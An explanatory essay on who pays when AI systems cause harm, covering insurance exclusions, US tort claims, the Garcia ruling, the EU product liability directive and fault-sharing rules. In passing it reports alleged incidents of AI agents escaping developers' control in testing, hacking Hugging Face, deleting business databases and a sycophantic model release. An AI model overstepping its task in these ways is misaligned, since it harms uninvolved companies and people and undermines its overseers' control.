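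Older policies usually don't mention AI, and insurers call any cover they provide for AI losses "silent". This can help the customer, since a policy that covers careless professional advice may still pay out if a chatbot wrote the advice. But it also leaves both sides unsure what is covered until someone makes a claim.

Every policy also has a deductible, the part of each loss that the insured business pays itself. An agency with a $5,000 deductible would get nothing for its $4,700 share of the loss from the faulty update.

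### Exclusions for generative AI

In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies:

- Form CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage, defamation and the other listed wrongs when they arise from generative AI.
- Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for defamation and the other listed wrongs.
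- Form CG 35 08 applies to separate policies that cover harm from a business's products or finished work.

These exclusions would not affect the $1,600 claim, which general liability insurance did not cover anyway, but they would affect the traveller with the nut allergy. They could also affect a small company whose chatbot tells customers that a competitor is under investigation for fraud. Since the forms are optional, two travel agencies whose policies look the same could have different cover.

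W. R. Berkley went further and drafted what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against company directors. It excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, by anyone. If the software firm's professional policy contained this exclusion, the insurer could reject claims about the faulty update entirely. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had all asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that point, so the requests don't show how many customers lost cover.

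Insurers can also restrict cover with a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. A broker at Lockton told the Financial Times in May 2025 that a policy covering up to $5 million might pay only $25,000 for AI-related liabilities. Suppose the software firm had such a policy and had promised the agencies full compensation. Of the $250,000, its insurer would pay at most $25,000 and the model provider at most $6,000. The firm would have to pay at least $219,000.

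Shared faults give insurers reason for caution because they can cause many claims at once. An insurer with 10,000 small customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $50,000 AI claim, should expect about 100 claims a year, costing $5 million. If the failures are independent, the number will be between 80 and 120 in most years. If all the customers use the same model, and the 1% is the chance of an update that makes every product fail at once, the average cost is still $5 million a year, but it comes as a single $500 million loss, perhaps once a century. A premium of $500 per customer covers the average in both cases, but it would leave the insurer far short of money in the year of the faulty update. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not an AI failure that caused thousands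 of losses together.

Large model providers also have trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although another person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Either amount is far less than the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement that year.

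### Policies written for AI

Other insurers have started to sell cover specifically for AI failures. Munich Re has offered insurance for the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims against a company whose AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, offers cover of up to $50 million for losses caused by AI agents and ties the insurance to an audit against its own safety standard. Prices generally depend on the individual system, and insurers seldom publish them.

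The condition in Armilla's policy affects which mistakes it covers. Suppose the software firm's chatbot answers 95% of questions correctly when the policy begins, and an update cuts that to 85%. Wrong answers rise from 50 to 150 per 1,000, and the policy could cover claims that result from the decline. But if accuracy stays at 95% and one of the usual 50 mistakes costs a traveller $1,600, the chatbot has performed as expected and the policy might pay nothing. The firm would also need records of the chatbot's initial accuracy, which many small firms probably don't keep.

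Insurance usually doesn't send the loss back up the chain, either. After paying a claim, an insurer can take over its customer's right to recover the money from whoever caused the loss (called subrogation), but it gets only the rights the customer had. If the software firm's insurer paid the full $250,000 and then pursued the model provider under the software firm's contract, the same $6,000 cap would apply.

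## Whom an injured person can sue

The $6,000 cap in the model provider's terms does not bind the traveller who lost $1,600. But a lawsuit also needs a legal ground, and the grounds differ for each company in the chain. In American, English and Canadian law, the main ones are:

| Defendant | Claim | What the injured person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Breach of contract | A promise, a breach of it and a resulting loss |
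| Deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | A duty of care, a false statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss |
| Any company in the chain | Negligence | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care and harm that resulted |
| Integrator, or a model provider with its own product | Strict product liability | A product, a defect in it, and an injury or property damage that the defect caused |
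| Model provider | Defective component | A defect in the model that caused the harm, or a large enough role in building the model into a product that became defective as a result |

### The deployer

The travel agency is the easiest company to sue, because the traveller knows its name and has a contract with it. In a contract claim, it generally doesn't matter how careful the agency was. Showing that the agency broke a promise is hard, because the booking terms offered only a 20% refund. The traveller would have to argue that the chatbot's later answer changed the terms, or that the agency can't go back on an answer after someone has relied on it.

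A claim for negligent misrepresentation, which Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada, avoids that problem but requires proof of carelessness. The agency could reply that it bought a reputable chatbot, loaded the correct terms and could not test the model. It is hard to tell from Moffatt's case how strong that reply is, because Air Canada told the tribunal almost nothing about its chatbot.

Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, would reject the agency's reply. He argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as a company is responsible for what its human writers publish and is bound by contracts its human agents sign. Otherwise, businesses could escape responsibility for mistakes by replacing people with AI.

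This is a good argument for making the agency pay the traveller, since the agency chose to use the chatbot and the traveller did not. It is a weaker argument for leaving the loss with the agency, because an employer can retrain an employee who keeps misquoting the refund terms, but the agency can't retrain the model.

### The integrator

The traveller has no contract with the software firm, so they would have to sue for negligence or over a defective product. Both claims are much more likely to succeed for injuries than for lost money. In English law and in many American states, a company usually has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. Strict product liability generally covers only injuries and damage to property other than the product itself.

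The traveller with the nut allergy could therefore sue the software firm, but the traveller who lost $1,600 probably could not. The law makes an exception for some businesses that supply information for others to rely on, and the second traveller's lawyer might argue that it covers the firm.

If the claim does get that far, the injured person may find it easier to win against the integrator than against the model provider. Many American states require the injured person to show that a safer and practical design existed. In a claim against the integrator, this could be as simple as showing that a program that copied the refund terms or the list of ingredients word for word would have given the right answer, while a claim against the model provider would require describing a better way to train a model.

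Job applicants have found another way to sue an integrator. Derek Mobley, who says more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's software, sued the company for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated, and the case does not depend on a foundation model. But it shows that a company that only supplies the software may have to defend a discrimination claim from applicants who did not choose that software.

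### The model provider

An injured person who wants to sue the model provider first has to find out which company it is. For a negligence claim, they must also prove that the provider took less care than it should have. Every provider's models make mistakes, so one false answer is weak evidence of carelessness. Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to fraud, lost his case against OpenAI partly because he couldn't show that the company had been at fault.

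Internal records would be better evidence. For example, a provider's tests might show that a new version often invents refund rules, or its staff might have raised doubts before an update, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did before the company released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. American plaintiffs can demand such records, but usually only after a judge has allowed the claim to proceed.

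The injured person can also argue that the model is a defective component of the software firm's product. American law usually protects the maker of a sound, multi-purpose component from claims over someone else's bad design. For instance, a steel company doesn't have to pay when a badly designed ladder collapses. A model provider will compare itself to the steel company, but if the same model misstates refund terms in one product after another, the model itself looks defective.

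### The ruling in Garcia

One American judge has allowed a component claim against a large AI company to proceed. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida let Megan Garcia pursue most of her claims over her son's death against Google and Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Both companies had asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling established no facts about what the chatbot or Google had done.

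Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and therefore not subject to strict product liability. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, for example in lawsuits over violent video games. Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but not where she complained about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

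Lena Kempe, a lawyer who advises technology companies, wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026) that the court had treated the company's language model as a product. The court's order was narrower, since it concerned defects in the app. Under this distinction, the answer "cancellation is free" looks like expression, while the lack of any check against the booking terms is a design choice, so a careful lawyer would build a case around the missing check.

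Conway also refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She wrote that the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and left the question open for later in the case.

*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations behind the component claim against Google, including that Google invented and first built the underlying model and contributed technology to the app's development. Conway noted that Character.AI's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough to support the claim. But Garcia had also alleged that the product could not have existed without Google's cloud services and specialised chips. Google's spokesperson said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created any component of the app, according to The Star's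 *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025).

A claim that Google aided and abetted the other company's wrongdoing also went ahead. It requires proof that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing, not just that it should have known. Garcia pointed to internal Google research into the dangers of its own models.

Kempe concluded that the whole AI supply chain could end up in court. This seems a fair warning but too strong a prediction. A company that sells API access is more clearly a component supplier than Google was, so an injured person could certainly sue it over a defective model. But Google's alleged role in building the product reflected an unusually close relationship. A software firm that pays $6,000 a year has no such relationship with its model provider, so the injured person would have to prove that the model itself was defective.

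The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will decide whether Garcia's allegations were true. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The bankruptcy would give a family with a new claim even more reason to also sue a second company.

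The ruling may also lead providers to change their contracts. Kempe advised AI companies to ban their customers from changing models or using them in high-risk areas such as mental health, and to make customers cover the cost of any lawsuits that result from such changes or uses. If providers follow this advice, the integrator could still have to pay for a successful claim against the model provider.

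Other families are suing model providers directly. A North Carolina couple allege that a dangerous version of Gemini on school-issued laptops drew their 13-year-old daughter into a life-threatening obsession, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. The school was in effect the deployer, but the product liability claim is against Google, which made both the model and the product. These are allegations, and the case reached a federal court in California only in November 2026.

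### Lawsuits by state governments

State governments can sue without having suffered a loss themselves. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

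OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published detailed reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Public nuisance covers more than noise and smoke. Local governments in California used it against former makers of lead paint, which agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Applying nuisance law to software tests would be new.

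The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, very little for OpenAI. They would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person who saw a misleading safety promise.

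Hugging Face would probably get little if the state won. In its complaint, the state asks that OpenAI return money or property it obtained improperly, but Hugging Face's main loss was the cost of its own clean-up.

Hugging Face could sue for that itself, but computer-intrusion laws generally require someone to have broken in on purpose, and OpenAI meant to run a hacking test, not to attack Hugging Face. A negligence claim would fit the facts better, though the limits on recovering purely financial losses might apply. In *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, Stan (2026) concluded in August that the law had no clear answer.

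Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. This is the state's description of its case, not a court's finding.

### The "autonomous AI" defence in California

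California does not let defendants avoid these claims by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The law, AB 316, has been in force since January 2026 and applies to defendants that developed, modified or used the system.

The California law does not make anyone newly liable. The injured person still has to prove every part of the claim, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that another company was at fault. The words "developed, modified or used" cover the whole chain, so neither OpenAI nor our five-person travel agency could blame a chatbot as if it were a separate person. The agency could still blame OpenAI, though.

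### Liability as an alternative to regulation

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

This policy depends on existing law being clear enough to make companies pay, and there is good reason to doubt that it is. Eastland found few precedents on who must pay for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, said it was still unsettled whether users share responsibility for the instructions they give. Weil (2026), who supports liability, also finds the law inadequate in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. Rossini (2026),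 in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the gaps as especially serious for model developers.

Two bills in Congress would fill these gaps in opposite ways. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court, for example over a defective design or a missing warning. A deployer would be liable mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, which could put a $6,000 cap in doubt.

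Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, had introduced the RISE Act three months earlier. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over mistakes its AI makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical information about the model. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output, so the deployer could still be sued.

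Neither bill seems to have become law. Both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has gone further than the United States in making software companies liable. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes a manufacturer pay for certain kinds of harm caused by its defective products, even if it was not careless. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

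Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products that come onto the EU market on or after 9 December. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the old rules continued only for products from before 9 December, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the wording.

A chatbot that was already on the market generally stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software. But the new directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. A software update alone could count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or raises the risk. Replacing the model behind an older chatbot might therefore bring it under the new directive.

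Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. That should cover both the software firm's chatbot and the model it reaches through an API. If a defect in the model makes the chatbot defective, the injured person can claim from both companies. If the model provider is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A free model released outside any commercial activity is exempt, so an integrator that builds on one is solely liable for the model's defects.

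Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied the old rules to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A model provider could argue that a chatbot's false answer is also information and not a product.

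The injured person has a fairly strong reply. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Unlike a newspaper, which prints one text that an editor can read in advance, a chatbot produces a new answer for each user, and the software that produces it is a product. Courts have not yet decided whether to accept this argument, and their decision could determine how useful the directive is against chatbots.

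### Proving a defect under the directive

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. This test covers foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A company would therefore find it harder to defend itself by pointing out that a teenager had broken its terms of use. A warning alone does not make an unsafe product safe, so a company could still be liable even if it had told users to check every answer.

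The directive also helps with evidence. Suppose a traveller in France has an allergic reaction after a chatbot describes a meal as free of nuts, and sues both the software firm and the model provider:

1. The traveller shows the court the chat and the hotel's correct list of ingredients. This only has to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders both companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can also require a company to present technical evidence in an understandable form.
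3. If a company refuses, the court presumes that its product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the companies comply but the system is too complex for the traveller to prove the defect, the traveller only has to show that a defect is likely. The traveller does not have to explain how the model works. The same help is available for proving that the defect caused the harm.
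5. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, an injured person does not need to run tests that swap models or products to find out where the failure began. Companies that can run these tests have a reason to do so, because otherwise they may not be able to rebut the presumption.

A component maker can escape liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions the integrator gave the component maker. The model provider would probably argue that the software firm should have made its chatbot copy the ingredients exactly.

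A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence. The defence would be hard to use for false answers, because everyone in the industry knows that models give them. A software company generally can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after launch if an update under its control caused it.

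No contract can limit what these companies owe the injured person, so a cap in the chatbot's terms of use would not affect the traveller's claim.

### Losses the directive leaves out

These advantages apply only to a few kinds of loss. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that the owner uses exclusively for work. It also covers the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. Only damage suffered by a human being gives rise to a claim, so a company cannot claim for its own losses.

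The rules treat objects and data differently when their owner uses them for both work and personal purposes. If a defective product destroys a laptop with such mixed use, the owner can claim for the laptop, but the preamble rules out a claim for any files on it that the owner used for both purposes.

Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not give rise to a claim by themselves. But a claim can include money lost as a result of a covered harm, such as wages an injured person could not earn.

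Many of the losses described so far would therefore fall outside the directive, even if they happened in the EU with a new product:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller's allergic reaction | Yes | Personal injury |
| Family photographs that an agent deletes | Yes, if there is no free way to restore them | Private data |
| The traveller's $1,600, or Moffatt's airfare | No | Purely financial loss |
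| The agency's refunds to its customers | No | A company's financial loss |
| PocketOS's booking records | No | A company's data |
| Jason Lemkin's database of business contacts | No | Data used for work |
| Hugging Face's clean-up | No | A company's costs |
| A job applicant's unfair rejection | No | Discrimination alone |
| A false accusation of fraud | No, unless it causes medically recognised psychological harm | Damage to reputation alone |

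A small deployer therefore can't use the directive to recover its own losses, and it may become a defendant. A company that puts its own name or trademark on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer is liable as one. If the travel agency offered the chatbot under its own brand, the injured traveller could claim the full amount from the agency without proving that it had been careless.

A deployer can benefit in one indirect way, because the directive lets someone who has taken over an injured person's rights bring the claim. If the agency paid for the traveller's hospital treatment and the traveller transferred the claim to it, the agency could perhaps sue the software firm and the model provider in the traveller's place. A health insurer could do the same. It is less clear whether the cap in the agency's contract with the software firm would still limit what the agency could recover.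 This route would not work for the $1,600, because the directive gives the traveller no claim for it.

### Recovering the money from a supplier

Under Article 14, a company that has paid an injured person under the directive can seek recourse against the other liable companies. National law determines the details.

Under Article 12(2), a company that builds someone else's software into its product has no right of recourse against the supplier if it waived that right in the contract and the supplier was small when it released the software. "Small" means fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million, counting related companies. The rule is meant to let a start-up sell software to a large manufacturer without risking bankruptcy if something goes wrong.

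The rule protects small suppliers, so it doesn't help a small integrator like our software firm, which is the customer of a large model provider. If the traveller in France won €100,000 from the software firm, the firm would want to recover some or all of it from the model provider, but would face the $6,000 cap in the provider's terms.

The directive does not make clear whether that cap would hold. The software firm could argue that a special rule allowing small suppliers to exclude recourse would be pointless if large ones could do it anyway. The provider could reply that the ban on limiting liability protects only the injured person, and that national law decides what companies can agree among themselves. Both readings are reasonable. The answer could matter more to integrators than anything else in the directive, because it determines whether they or the model providers pay for injuries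 that a faulty model causes.

### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims under national law, including for people and companies with losses that the product rules exclude. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, once a claimant had proved a company's fault, courts would also have presumed that it had caused the AI's output.

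The proposal covered any type of victim and any loss that national law recognised, so a small business or a rejected job applicant could have used it. But they would still have had to prove fault. The disclosure rule would also not have applied to a travel chatbot, because it is not a high-risk system.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after member states and the European Parliament failed to agree on it. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, names Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the law. Uuk says they worry that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm.

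Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, says the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act lets the Commission demand information from model providers and fine them. But a fine does not compensate a company whose systems an agent has broken into, so the two sides are partly addressing different problems.

### The German ruling on Google's AI summaries

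National law can cover losses that the product directive leaves out. In June 2026, before the directive applied to any product, a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. According to Schneier, Google argued that users could check the facts and generally knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

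The Georgia judge who ruled for OpenAI in Walters's case took a very different view of what readers believe. The facts also differed. The journalist in that case had not believed ChatGPT's false summary, while Google shows its summaries to huge numbers of people looking for quick answers. Both are decisions by single courts, and Schneier treats the German one as a ruling that might not hold.

If it does hold, Google could face many claims. Schneier cites tests in which the summaries were wrong about 10% of the time and calculates that Google produces 16,000 false summaries per second. That figure assumes that every one of Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year produces a summary, so the true number must be lower. Most of the errors are harmless, but some are not. One summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and his lawsuit against Google in Ontario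 is still pending.

Google trained the model, built the search product and showed the summaries to the public, so the court did not have to decide which of several companies was responsible. If a travel agency's website displayed a false summary from someone else's model, the agency would be the first candidate for liability under the court's reasoning, because the summary would be an expression of the agency's business.

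## How fault is divided and whether damages can be collected

Suppose the traveller with the nut allergy sues the travel agency, the software firm and the model provider in an American court over a $100,000 hospital bill, and the jury finds that all three were careless. The jury assigns each company a percentage of the fault, and may assign some to the traveller too, perhaps for ignoring a website notice to check ingredients with the hotel. How much the traveller collects depends on those percentages, the state's rules and which companies can still pay.

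### When the injured person is partly at fault

Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the award by the injured person's own share of the fault. Under contributory negligence, an older rule, someone who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. Most states compromise by reducing the award up to a threshold of fault and denying it beyond that. The state counts below come from *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a survey by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, last updated in June 2026.

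| Rule | Award if the traveller is 10% at fault | 50% at fault | 60% at fault | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative negligence | $90,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | 10 |
| Modified, 51% bar | $90,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 25 |
| Modified, 50% bar | $90,000 | $0 | $0 | 10 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $0 | 4, plus Washington, D.C. |

South Dakota has its own rule, under which an injured person can recover damages only if their negligence was slight. Many states also make exceptions for certain kinds of claims.

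Because of the thresholds, a tiny disagreement about fault can make a large difference in damages. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026): a person who is 50.1% at fault recovers nothing, while one who is 49.9% at fault may recover a lot.

Under these rules, an AI company's notice telling users to check its chatbot's answers helps the company argue that a user who didn't check was partly at fault, even if the notice doesn't defeat the claim on its own. The tribunal in Moffatt's case did not expect him to check, but in Maryland or Virginia, a negligence claim like his could have failed if a jury found the customer just 1% at fault.

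### When a company cannot pay

Now suppose the jury puts 10% of the fault on the traveller, none on the agency, 60% on the software firm and 30% on the model provider, but the software firm has gone out of business. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the traveller collects $30,000 from the model provider and loses the other $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the traveller can collect the full $90,000 from the model provider.

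Fourteen states use several liability and seven use joint and several liability, according to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026). The other 29 mix the two. In Iowa, for instance, only a defendant with at least half of the fault can owe more than its own share, and only for economic losses such as medical bills. In California negligence cases, any careless defendant can owe all of the economic losses, whatever its share of the fault, but only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.

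Florida's rule could have mattered in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies and Google. If a jury had found both companies negligent and put 70% of the fault on Character Technologies, Google would have owed only 30% of the damages. Garcia would have had to collect the rest from Character Technologies, which was bankrupt by October 2026. The settlement avoided that problem, at least if the companies paid before the bankruptcy.

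A defendant in Florida can also blame a company that the injured person hasn't sued. If the defendant names that company and proves its fault, the jury can assign the company a share of the blame, and the injured person cannot collect that share of the damages in that lawsuit. So a traveller who sued only the software firm could lose the model provider's share. But the software firm would at least have to identify the provider and prove what it did wrong, which the traveller might not be able to do.

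A defendant that pays more than its share can usually seek the excess from the other careless companies through a contribution claim. This doesn't help if those companies have no money, and Alabama generally doesn't allow contribution between careless defendants. Under Alabama's contributory negligence rule, a user who is even 1% at fault gets nothing. If the user is not at fault, a company that is 1% at fault may have to pay all the damages.

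Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the damages it owes "judgment-proof". Its victims go without full compensation, and the company has less reason to be careful.

### Colorado's rule for discrimination claims

Section 6-1-1707 of a 2026 Colorado law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires courts to divide fault between AI developers and the customers who deploy their tools according to their relative fault. It covers claims under the state's anti-discrimination laws when an automated tool materially influenced a decision about, for example, a job or a loan.

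For example, a rejected job applicant might win $50,000 from an employer and the firm that sold it a screening tool. If the court puts 60% of the fault on the employer and 40% on the firm, they owe $30,000 and $20,000. The section doesn't create new joint and several liability, but it keeps whatever existing law allows. Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 13-21-111.5* generally limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the fault. In *Blakeland v Taghavi* (2023), the Colorado Court of Appeals applied that limit even to environmental damage that the trial court had found impossible to divide. So if the screening firm went bankrupt, the applicant would probably lose the $20,000.

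This is somewhat uncertain because the general limit refers to "negligence or fault", while discrimination is a violation of a statute. *Non-Party Liability*, a chapter of a guide to Colorado law, describes a related question as undecided: whether a defendant that violates a statute can shift part of the damages to the plaintiff or to companies outside the lawsuit.

A developer shares the fault only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, advertised, documented or otherwise provided for. An employer that violates a general-purpose chatbot's terms by using it to rank applicants may therefore have no developer to share the fault with. A model provider that didn't know its model was part of the screening tool can also fall outside the section. The employer and the screening firm would then presumably divide all the fault between them, even if the bias came from the model.

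The section voids any indemnity that covers a developer's or deployer's liability for its own part in the discrimination. The screening firm therefore couldn't use its standard terms to make the employer pay the $20,000. The rule doesn't apply to a developer that gave its customers the required documentation if the customer used the tool in a way the developer hadn't provided for. Both companies can still buy insurance.

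### An experiment on blaming the AI

All these rules apply to whatever percentages of fault the jury assigns. But jurors may blame the AI itself, which can't be a defendant or pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that share of the blame goes.

They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four invented cases, each with a $100,000 loss:

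- A man shares fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ends up in hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces long passages for strangers, and the publisher cancels the book deal.
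- A restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix a slow website, and the agent deletes a neighbour's business records from the server they share.

In the first phase, the jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI system could not legally bear any fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and gave a final answer using a calculator that showed the result.

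Of the 190 participants whose first-phase answers both passed an attention check, 69 (36%) put some fault on the AI in at least one case. They did so more often in the novel and server cases, where the AI company had helped cause the loss.

Three jurors gave the same first answer in the case of the novel: 10% to the author, 40% to the AI company, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI. Their second answers were quite different:

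| | Author | AI company | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First juror | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Second juror | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Third juror | 25% | 30% | 45% |

The first juror gave the AI's whole 15% to the company that made it. The second scaled the other three parties' shares up to total 100%, keeping their proportions roughly the same. The third gave more to the author and the editor and reduced the company's original share.

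Nguyen and colleagues measured this "blame leakage" in two ways. The absolute measure compares each second answer with what the first juror did, so any noticeable part of the AI's fault that doesn't go to the company counts as leakage. By this measure, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). The proportional measure compares each second answer with simple rescaling, so the second juror's answer no longer counts as leakage. By this measure, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This excludes two answers that had put all of the fault on the AI, leaving nothing to rescale.

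The 73% figure matters mainly to readers who already think the company should carry all of its AI's fault. The 27% figure is better evidence that jurors turned against the victim or the user, similar to the "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person takes the blame for a machine. But it represents only 26 answers, about 7% of the 389 that passed the attention check. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the change may just be jurors reconsidering their first answers.

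A shift like the third juror's can be expensive for the individual victim. The table below compares the third juror's answer with the first juror's, assuming that the editor has no money.

| Rule | Author collects if fault is 10% author, 55% company, 35% editor | Author collects if fault is 25% author, 30% company, 45% editor |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $90,000 | $30,000 |
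| Editor's share split between author and company in proportion to their fault | $84,615 | $54,545 |
| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $75,000 |

The 51% threshold produces the largest drop, $60,000, because the shift moves the company across it. The third rule in the table is a compromise that some American courts and statutes use. In one California case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, an injured driver was 20% at fault and a solvent defendant 10%, so the court split an insolvent defendant's share between them two to one.

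The experiment leaves out much of what happens in a real trial. The mock jurors did not deliberate, and each case was a single paragraph with no lawyers arguing. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Real verdict forms also don't list the AI as a party, so real jurors never have to take back a share of fault they have already assigned to it.

We can also learn little from the experiment about how jurors would divide fault along a longer value chain. Nguyen and colleagues call the AI company the "deployer", but the company both trained the AI and offered it to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. They treated the two roles as one because they expect large companies to settle such questions by contract. That is reasonable for Microsoft and OpenAI, but a software firm that pays $6,000 a year has to accept the model provider's terms. The restaurant owner, whom the study calls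 a user, is in a similar position to the travel agency. Jurors who moved the AI's fault to him moved it to a small business that had used AI in its own work.

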